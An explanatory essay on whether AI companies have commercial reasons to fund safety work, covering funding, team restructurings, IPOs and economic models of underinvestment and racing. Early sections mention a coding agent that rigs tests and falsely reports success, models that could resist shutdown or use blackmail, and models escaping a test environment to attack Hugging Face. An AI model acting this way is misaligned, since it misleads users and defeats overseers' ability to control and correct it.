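# Commercial incentives for safety work at AI companies, and how long safety teams and staff last

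## What safety work at AI companies is, and who pays for it

Safety work at an AI company is what its staff do to keep its systems from causing harm, whether the harm starts with the system or with a person using it. It includes research, engineering, testing and writing rules. Much of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They pay for it from the same revenue and investment they use to build and sell the models.

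Safety work is therefore one business expense among others, which raises the questions of whether companies fund it, whether customers and investors reward them for it, and whether it lasts once started. The answers depend a good deal on the kind of work.

### The kinds of work

Alignment work aims to make an AI system do what its makers and users intend and not pursue other ends. Suppose a programmer with no harmful intent asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent fails to find the fault, rewrites the test so that it always passes, and reports that the job is done. Anthropic described more serious failures of this kind in its prospectus (or S-1), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages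 of risks*, the company said that models could "resist shutdown", use blackmail to stay in operation, or gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intent.

Misuse safeguards stop people from using a system to do harm. For example, if a user asks for malware that will lock a hospital's files, a filter catches the request and the system refuses. A perfectly obedient model would still write the malware, even though it would never fake the programmer's test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic says in the prospectus that it has strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes to block such uses. The faked test harms a paying customer, but the malware harms a hospital that may have bought nothing from the developer. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality.

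Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, usually before the company releases it. A tester might ask a model to break into a copy of a bank's network and record whether it succeeds without help. OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness for this purpose in 2023, and Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological threats and greater autonomy among the risks it assessed. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model it had given that rating. Test results give executives grounds for adding safeguards or holding back a release, but testing makes a model safer only if they act on the results.

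Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. For example, if a chatbot tells a student that her flawed essay is excellent, a researcher might examine the numerical activity inside the model to see whether it reflects errors the chatbot didn't mention. Policy and ethics staff might decide whether a chatbot should discuss dieting with a thirteen-year-old, or study how AI affects jobs. Anthropic, for instance, publishes an index of how people use its Claude models across the economy, and Hindustan Times reports that the company has committed $200 million to work with governments on economic and social effects.

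These categories overlap in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a repository on which much open-source AI development depends. This failure of alignment happened during an evaluation. The categories still matter for judging a company's claims, because a developer that spent heavily on filters and almost nothing on alignment could truthfully say that it invested in safety.

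### Where the work sits, and who decides

A developer can put its safety staff in a safety unit, a named team with its own head and responsibility for safety, or have them work among the people who build the models. It can also bring in outside evaluators, who work for another organisation.

In July 2026, OpenAI moved towards embedding its safety teams in research. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that Chen justified the change by saying safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent, and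 less able to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

Both points can be true. Embedded staff are likely to learn of a problem sooner, while staff who report directly to top management can press an objection even if the head of research disagrees. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out, in fairness to OpenAI, that a central team also has weaknesses, because its assessors sit too far from the engineering and colleagues may file its warnings without acting on them.

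Outside evaluators do not report to the developer's managers, but they usually need the developer's permission to test a model, and the developer decides what to do with the results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will join a general slowdown in AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

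Safety staff need management to provide compute as well as salaries. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and nobody can study a large model without running it. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of the company's compute to the effort, and the team then depended on executives to deliver it. Executives can also move resources away. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* cites a Fortune report that chief executive Sam Altman had urged employees to abandon "side quests" while the company reallocated computing resources and prepared for a possible stock market listing. A robotics team draws on the same pool of resources as a safety team.

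The board oversees the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake, that generally elects a majority of the directors. It also describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Outsiders can't tell from these arrangements who decides whether to release a particular model. OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, and The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the decision.

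### How frontier developers get their money

Customers and investors supply the money, and AI companies spend a large part of it on compute. Anthropic's accounts are the clearest example. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), citing the amended prospectus of 2 November, reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, mainly because of a non-cash charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

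Anthropic, by comparison, has about $895.4 billion of commitments to buy or lease, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, which roughly equals a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace (about $68 billion). The total depends on what is counted. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a sceptical column written when the prospectus came out, puts the deals that Anthropic cannot cancel at roughly $500 billion, including $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can stop spending whenever they like. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing, and its safety staff have to make their case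 for money and time under that pressure.

OpenAI relies more on investors. It raised $122 billion in 2026 before trying to raise more in the autumn, and its latest quarterly operating loss, including pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Exame rightly adds that an accounting loss differs from the cash a company burns. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit. Its difficulty was in finishing the round, since it had already closed a first portion of about $11 billion on 6 November, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*. The company has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in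 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a month and needs a constant inflow of capital from loans, private investors or a listing.

Other developers can draw on a parent company's money. Google and Meta fund their AI research largely from established businesses. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceX.AI. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its stock market listing in June 2026, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares its underwriters bought. SpaceX.AI also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for compute, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place.

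Investors in AI developers are often their suppliers too. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it compute and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon also sells Anthropic compute and owns a stake of similar size. When a developer trains and sells more, such investors profit from both their compute sales and their stakes.

### The two share listings

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It made the filing public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had priced them at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 set on 10 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private placement with six technology companies, including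 Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, raised another $26 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the close on 24 November they had fallen below $83, amid a general sell-off of technology stocks and growing questions about AI safety, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). The fall does not reduce the money Anthropic has already raised, but its managers now have to answer for a public share price.

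OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and at first planned to sell shares before the end of the year, but it has not yet listed. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of the concern about safety at the time. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it is easier to talk about future catastrophe than about present concerns when investors are waiting for a return on more than $180 billion. At the start of December OpenAI was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's flotation, which TechCentral.ie presents as the cause of the delay, cannot fully explain it, because Altman had given up on 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares traded. In late November, traders on the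 prediction market Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would officially announce a listing by June 2027 at about 28%, down from over 50% at the beginning of the month.

### Unit, function, person and promise

Whether safety work "lasts" depends on whether one is counting teams, tasks, staff or promises. A team can close while its tasks continue elsewhere. Staff can leave a team that continues without them, or stay at the company after their team closes. A promise can also lapse without any change to the company's structure.

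Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and handed biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the responsibility by subject, so they disagree mostly about whether the team still exists as a unit. The work plainly continued, since OpenAI slowed a model on cyber grounds in August and gave Astra its Critical rating in September. But two decisions within weeks of the change are weak evidence that the work remained as strong as before.

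People who leave a safety team sometimes stay at the company or return to safety work later. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team for about five months, stayed at the company and moved to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of the team, moved to research on AI reasoning in mid-2024 and left OpenAI in May 2026. A count of departures made that summer would have included him, but in October he announced that he was coming back to work on safety, saying his absence had turned out to be more like a sabbatical.

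Promises are the hardest of the four to track. Some are specific, like the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to Superalignment, a team it dissolved in May 2024, while others state an intention. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary in training and releasing its systems to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reprints. Three weeks earlier, the prospectus had given Mowshowitz the impression that Anthropic was playing down, for investors, its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His impression and Amodei's pledge are compatible, since a company may hold back its own model without agreeing to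 slow the whole field alone. But as Amodei worded the pledge, Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough to go ahead.

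## Why a profitable firm may spend too little on safety

If a company decides for itself when a model is safe enough, and its managers care only about profit, they will stop spending on safety when another dollar would save the company less than a dollar in expected losses. They won't count losses that fall on other people. A firm can therefore be well run, know its risks exactly and face no competition, and still spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.

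### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer is about to release a model that could cause one large accident. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of the accident is 5%. Spending lowers the chance according to the formula

chance of an accident = 0.05 / (1 + s)

where s is safety spending in units of $100 million. The first $100 million halves the chance to 2.5%, and $900 million brings it down to 0.5%. The accident would cause a total loss of $200 billion, of which the developer would bear $8 billion (80 units) through compensation, repairs and lost sales.

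The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss:

s + 80 × 0.05 / (1 + s) = s + 4 / (1 + s)

Each extra unit of spending costs 1 and cuts the expected loss by 4 / (1 + s)². The developer should stop where the two are equal, which is when (1 + s)² = 4. That gives s = 1, so the developer spends $100 million.

If the developer had to count the whole $200 billion (2,000 units), the 4 in the formula would become 100. Then (1 + s)² = 100, so s = 9, and the developer would do best to spend $900 million.

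Suppose a safety researcher at this developer asks for a second $100 million. The money would cut the chance of an accident from 2.5% to about 1.7%, reducing expected losses by $67 million for the developer and by about $1.7 billion for everyone combined, including the developer. A manager acting for the shareholders would turn the request down. Raising total safety spending to $900 million would leave the developer $640 million worse off and everyone combined $3.2 billion better off.

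Doubling the developer's share of the loss from $8 billion to $16 billion would raise its safety spending to only about $183 million. If its share were $2 billion or less, it would spend nothing. The exact figures depend on the invented formula, but a firm that bears only part of the loss will stop spending too early whenever each extra dollar buys a little less safety than the one before.

### Why the firm's share of the loss is small

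A profitable firm may spend too little on safety mainly because much of the harm is an externality. A customer whose coding agent fakes a test can complain, demand a refund or switch to another supplier, but a hospital that loses its files to AI-written malware cannot put that kind of pressure on the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction between product and non-product accidents, and argues that market pressure adds to the threat of lawsuits mostly for product accidents. He thinks the market disciplines firms too weakly over catastrophes that hit outsiders, and recommends insurance as part of the remedy. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in that recommendation, although the company did not fund the research.

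Courts can shift some of the loss back to the developer by making it compensate outsiders. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and limited liability means its shareholders lose at most what their shares are worth. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when the damages it might owe exceed its assets. Suppose a court would hold the developer in the example liable for the full $200 billion, but it owns only $50 billion. It has 500 units to lose, so (1 + s)² comes to 25 and it spends $400 million, less than half the best amount. The victims or the government bear the other $150 billion. If managers also expect the government to rescue the company after a disaster, they have even less to lose.

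The largest developers may have much more at stake than this. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A 10% fall in the shares of a company that size would cost its owners $200 billion, as much as the entire accident in the example, even if no court awarded damages. This is a serious objection to the simple argument, but it holds only if investors learn of the accident, trace it to the right developer and expect it to hurt future profits. They might well do so after a public disaster, but many smaller harms to outsiders would never affect the share price. The objection also fails for the worst accidents, because a share price can't fall by more than 100%, however many people are killed.

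Firms have another reason to spend too little on safety research, because rivals can copy it. If a new safety technique costs $300 million to invent and would save each of five similar developers $100 million in accidents, the firm that invents it loses $200 million, while the five together gain $200 million. Trout lists these spillovers and the large upfront cost of research among the reasons to expect too little safety research.

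A serious accident at one AI developer could also damage the reputation of all the others. Trout calls such an event an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. A developer has no reason to count the damage to its rivals when deciding how much to spend on safety. But it does have a reason to give them any safety methods it has already developed, since their accidents could hurt it too.

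Even a clear-headed firm has these reasons to underspend on safety. Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders tend to be overconfident, which can make them spend less than would be best for their own shareholders. If the managers in the example believed that the chance of an accident was 1% rather than 5%, they would spend nothing.

### A provider and its client firms

Most AI errors are far smaller than the accident in the example, and many happen in products that other companies build on a developer's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy asks how much safety the market produces when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In his example, travel agencies use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays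 a fine.

The provider pays nothing when this happens. It gains from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model. The companies move in this order:

1. The provider enters the market and chooses how much to spend on safety.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The clients choose how much to produce, and the total determines their prices.

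Tsoy solves the model backwards, since the provider can foresee how clients will respond to whatever it does. He measures safety spending by the number of examples, or data points, that a company collects for safety training. A client's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (n_eff)^β, with n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | the client's cost per unit of output, including the cost of accidents |
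| a | what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model |
| b | the size of the penalty for imperfect safety training |
| n_eff | the effective number of safety data points behind the client's version of the model |
| β | how quickly the penalty shrinks as safety data grows (above 0) |
| k | the number of data points the client collects |
| n | the number of data points the provider collects |
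| ρ | how well the provider's data carries over to the client's task (between 0 and 1) |

The 1 added to n stands for the safety the model has before any extra training. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 1 (again, invented values), 9,999 data points from the provider count for as much as 100 of the client's own, because the square root of 10,000 is 100. If the client then adds 100 data points about its own customers, n_eff doubles to 200 and the penalty halves, from b/100 to b/200. Each of the provider's data points is less useful to a client than one of the client's own, but it helps every client.

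A client keeps collecting data until the next data point would cost more than it saves. This sets its target for n_eff, and it collects only as much data as it needs to reach that target after counting the provider's work. With a target of 250, a client collects 150 data points if the provider's work is worth 100 data points, and 70 if it is worth 180. The total stays at 250 unless the provider's work alone is worth more than that.

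Tsoy models the fees with Nash-in-Nash bargaining, a standard method in which each client and the provider split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking all other deals as given. The gain is what the client earns with the model minus what it would earn without it. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider gets half the gain. A fee per token (roughly, per word) gives the provider less, because the client produces less and uses the model less. The provider therefore also invests less in safety.

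### Who invests too much, and who too little

Tsoy finds that competing clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and wins business from other agencies. The agency gains those sales, but the industry doesn't, because other agencies lose them. All the agencies have the same incentive, so they all spend more and much of the advantage cancels out.

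The effect can be large. With five clients whose products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β still at 1, his formulas give a target for safety data about 53% above the level that is best for industry profit.

"Too much" here means too much for the industry's owners. Tsoy also calculates the level of safety that maximizes what he calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit to consumers. In the same example, the clients fall about 3% short of that level, and they exceed it only if their products are closer substitutes. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and Tsoy's calculations do not include outsiders. When he adds the harm to consumers, the best level of safety can go up or down. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more, and greater use causes more of the accidents that training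 cannot prevent.

Competition doesn't always make firms spend more on safety. It gives clients a reason to outdo each other on safety, but it also cuts their profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. In Tsoy's model, adding clients lowers each client's safety target.

The provider spends money on safety before it negotiates the fee, so each client has to pay only part of what the finished work is worth to it. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a subscription and ρ is 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter as many data points as would be best for the industry, as long as clients are still adding data of their own. The clients would be willing to pay jointly for more, but each negotiates separately.

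Tsoy says only that the provider "may" invest too little, because competition among its clients can also lead it to invest more. Clients who compete on safety will pay more for it than it is worth to the industry, and some of that money reaches the provider. With enough clients, the provider can even invest so much that the clients stop investing altogether.

His equations also imply that a product isn't necessarily less safe when the provider spends too little on safety. As long as clients are topping up safety to reach their own target, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. This wastes money, because every travel agency pays separately to fix a fault that the provider could have fixed once. Safety does fall short when the provider could have profitably exceeded the clients' target but didn't.

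### What minimum-safety rules do in Tsoy's model

A regulator could require each client's finished product to reach a minimum level of safety. This changes nothing if clients already aim higher. Otherwise, clients have to meet the minimum, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider. Clients would then cut back their own work, but not by enough to reduce the total.

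In the model, strict rules lower profits, so clients may decide not to use AI and the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this, but someone has to pay for them. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough that everyone complies.

In an extension, he makes the provider share liability for accidents. If the law only moves some existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and safety doesn't change. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If training can't, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable, so the provider usually spends less on safety.

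Tsoy says the model covers frequent, lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. His cost formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates, which is plausible for bad advice or abusive language. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that help to start an epidemic. The model also assumes that the cost of an accident falls on a firm that buys from the provider, and it affects the provider only through the fee. The loss from malware that locks a hospital's files falls on no such customer. So the model gives some reason to expect developers to fix faults that embarrass their clients, but very little reason to expect them to fix faults that harm outsiders.

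### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar chain and reach a more worrying result about regulation. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for one use. The regulator first announces its rules, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then makes the AI safe up to some level, and the specialist can add more safety. Safer products earn more revenue, but each firm's cost is quadratic, so doubling the safety it adds quadruples its cost.

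In a simple case that shows how a rule can backfire, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, two firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50. The developer receives half of the 0.50 in revenue and subtracts its cost of 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can then do no safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist pays about 0.240 for the work and receives 0.245 in revenue, barely enough to stay in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, so a badly chosen minimum could lower safety by almost a quarter.

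Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some weak rule of this kind exists for every split of the revenue that leaves both firms with a share. In their simulations where the firms choose both safety and performance, rules again backfire when the required minimum is just below the level the firms would have reached anyway and applies mainly to the specialist.

Rules on both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would prefer this outcome even without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. The rule makes both promises binding, which may help to explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

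Tsoy finds no backfiring in his own model. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost function and to their omission of competition and detailed bargaining among client firms. The most important assumption seems to be how the downstream firm responds when the developer does less. Laufer and colleagues' specialist normally adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. A minimum standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's clients already make up the difference to reach their own target, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

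The more accurate assumption probably depends on the product. A bank that adapts a model for its customers may have a firm idea of how safe the model needs to be, and will keep working until it reaches that level. A small company that adds a few filters to a model it buys behaves more like the specialist, and a weak rule that applies only to such companies could do harm.

### Reputation and new competitors

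Neither of these models accounts for the possibility that some developers have more to lose from a scandal than others. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) starts from that possibility. An established company competes with a newcomer, and each suffers reputational damage if its model falls below a certain standard of safety. The established company faces the stricter standard. The paper justifies this on the grounds that regulators often concentrate on models trained with the most computing power, and that a company with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to have its failures found out.

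Each company trains a simple statistical model, a linear regression, and chooses how many training examples will show the best-performing answer and how many will show the safest one. The two answers differ, so making the model safer lowers its performance somewhat. Researchers call this loss, plus any extra money or time spent on safety, the alignment tax.

Suppose first that the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer faces no safety standard. The newcomer can still match the established company's performance with a finite amount of data. More data can't remove the established company's handicap, because the company deliberately trains part of its model towards a different goal.

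When the established company has limited data, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. Using an estimate of how language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues find three ranges. When the established company has little data, the newcomer needs roughly as much. In a middle range, if the established company's data grows tenfold, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much as before. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing. The advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety standards move closer together and as safe answers become more similar to high-performing ones.

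The paper presents this mainly as good news for competition, since it makes large AI companies easier to challenge. The effect on safety is mixed. Fear of scandal makes the established company invest in safety, but it also lets a less careful rival catch up, at least if customers choose on performance alone. Regulators could hold both companies to the same standard, but that would make it harder for new firms to enter. Because the model keeps safety standards fixed, it is of little use for predicting what happens once developers start to race each other.

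The result depends heavily on the alignment tax. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, because the firm has already chosen the balance of safety and usefulness that costs it least, and extra data only brings the model closer to that balance. If he is right about most everyday errors, a careful developer gives up little by fixing them. Jagadeesan and colleagues' assumption fits better when a user wants something dangerous, since that user will think a model that refuses has performed badly.

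### How much society should spend

None of the three models assigns a dollar value to a catastrophe. Jones (2025) tries to in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using the methods governments use to value safety measures. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next twenty years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

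For comparison, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high.

The 5% figure is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much a government should spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Jones models this and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Other assumptions justify much larger sums. The post *preventing the terminator scenario*, which summarizes the paper on the investment writer's blog klementoninvesting, gives 5.9% of GDP a year for one case where the spending cuts the risk by only 20%, and 29.5% when future generations also count.

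These estimates are rough. Policymakers normally apply the $10 million figure to things like road safety, where a rule slightly lowers the risk for each of many people, and applying it to the death of everyone at once is a stretch. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of AI safety research removes, either. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. But the case for spending more doesn't rest on his model alone. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher government spending against catastrophes, including AI disasters, even for people who don't accept longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

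No single company could afford even the low end of Jones's range, which is 1% of US output. That output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 1% is about $300 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The people who run AI companies would die in the same catastrophe, but this doesn't help much. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and each person values removing that risk at $100,000. Removing it is then worth $500 million to the staff, which might persuade them to spend a good deal more than profit alone would justify, but it is worth $34 trillion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

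## What competition and release dates do to safety work

Safety work takes time as well as money, and a developer can lose customers to rivals while it does that work. The faster the rivals move, the more it loses with each week of delay. Even a developer with no competitors has reasons to underspend on safety, and competition adds another.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

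A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival, ranging from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters little if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a lot if they range from 0 to 1.

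Suppose two teams are racing, with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, no disaster can happen, and each has a 50% chance of winning and building a successful AI. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning and succeeding rises to about 53.6% (0.9 × 59.5%). The careful team's chance drops to 40.5%, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

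The cuts stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A small further cut raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times the size of the cut, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives

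s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, s is 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster. Each team's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 25%, and neither has gained any advantage over the other.

### More rivals, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that each know their own capability but not their rivals'. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. With two fully hostile teams and μ still at 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

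If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by setting its safety just more than Δ below the leader's, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the hostility between teams and 1 is full hostility. The leader can make overtaking pointless by choosing s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

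These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for four sets of values:

| Teams | μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because having more teams then makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking a gamble. Reducing hostility between teams and making skill more important always lower the risk.

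Teams are safest in every row when they don't know how far along they or their rivals are, since a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues still don't recommend secrecy in general, because it can get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. At low levels of hostility, teams that know everything can also be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

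Frontier developers are probably closest to the last column, because they publish test scores and customers can compare their models within days of a release. But the AI business differs from this race in ways that make the percentages useless as forecasts. A developer that falls behind on one release can keep selling its older models and catch up with the next. Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down, either. For example, a coding agent that stops faking tests is both safer and a better product. The race model fits best if developers believe that one of them is about to gain a permanent lead.

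### When firms have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a problem that companies can change. They identify five conditions that make a company more willing to develop AI responsibly if others do the same:

- It trusts the others to cooperate (high trust).
- It expects large benefits if everyone cooperates (shared upside).
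- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (low exposure).
- It gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful (low advantage).
- It expects to do badly if everyone cuts corners (shared downside).

Trust can decide the outcome even when the other conditions are fairly good. For example, the two hostile teams in the first row of the table don't know their own or each other's capability. If they can choose only between complete safety and a safety level of 0.5, each has a 50% chance of success when both choose complete safety. A team that cuts its safety while the other doesn't lowers its own chance to about 44%. But a team that keeps complete safety while the other cuts has only a 12.5% chance, compared with 25% if both cut. Complete safety is therefore a team's better choice only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too.

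A team did gain from the smaller cut, from 1 to 0.9. An agreement between these teams would need a way to detect small breaches as well as large ones, which is harder.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think some of the obstacles are mistakes. Companies may believe they can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they really do. They may also focus on gaining more than a rival when both could gain. Correcting such beliefs could help, especially between countries with different languages and cultures. It won't help when a company is right that it would lose a lot by delaying.

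### What a delay might cost Anthropic

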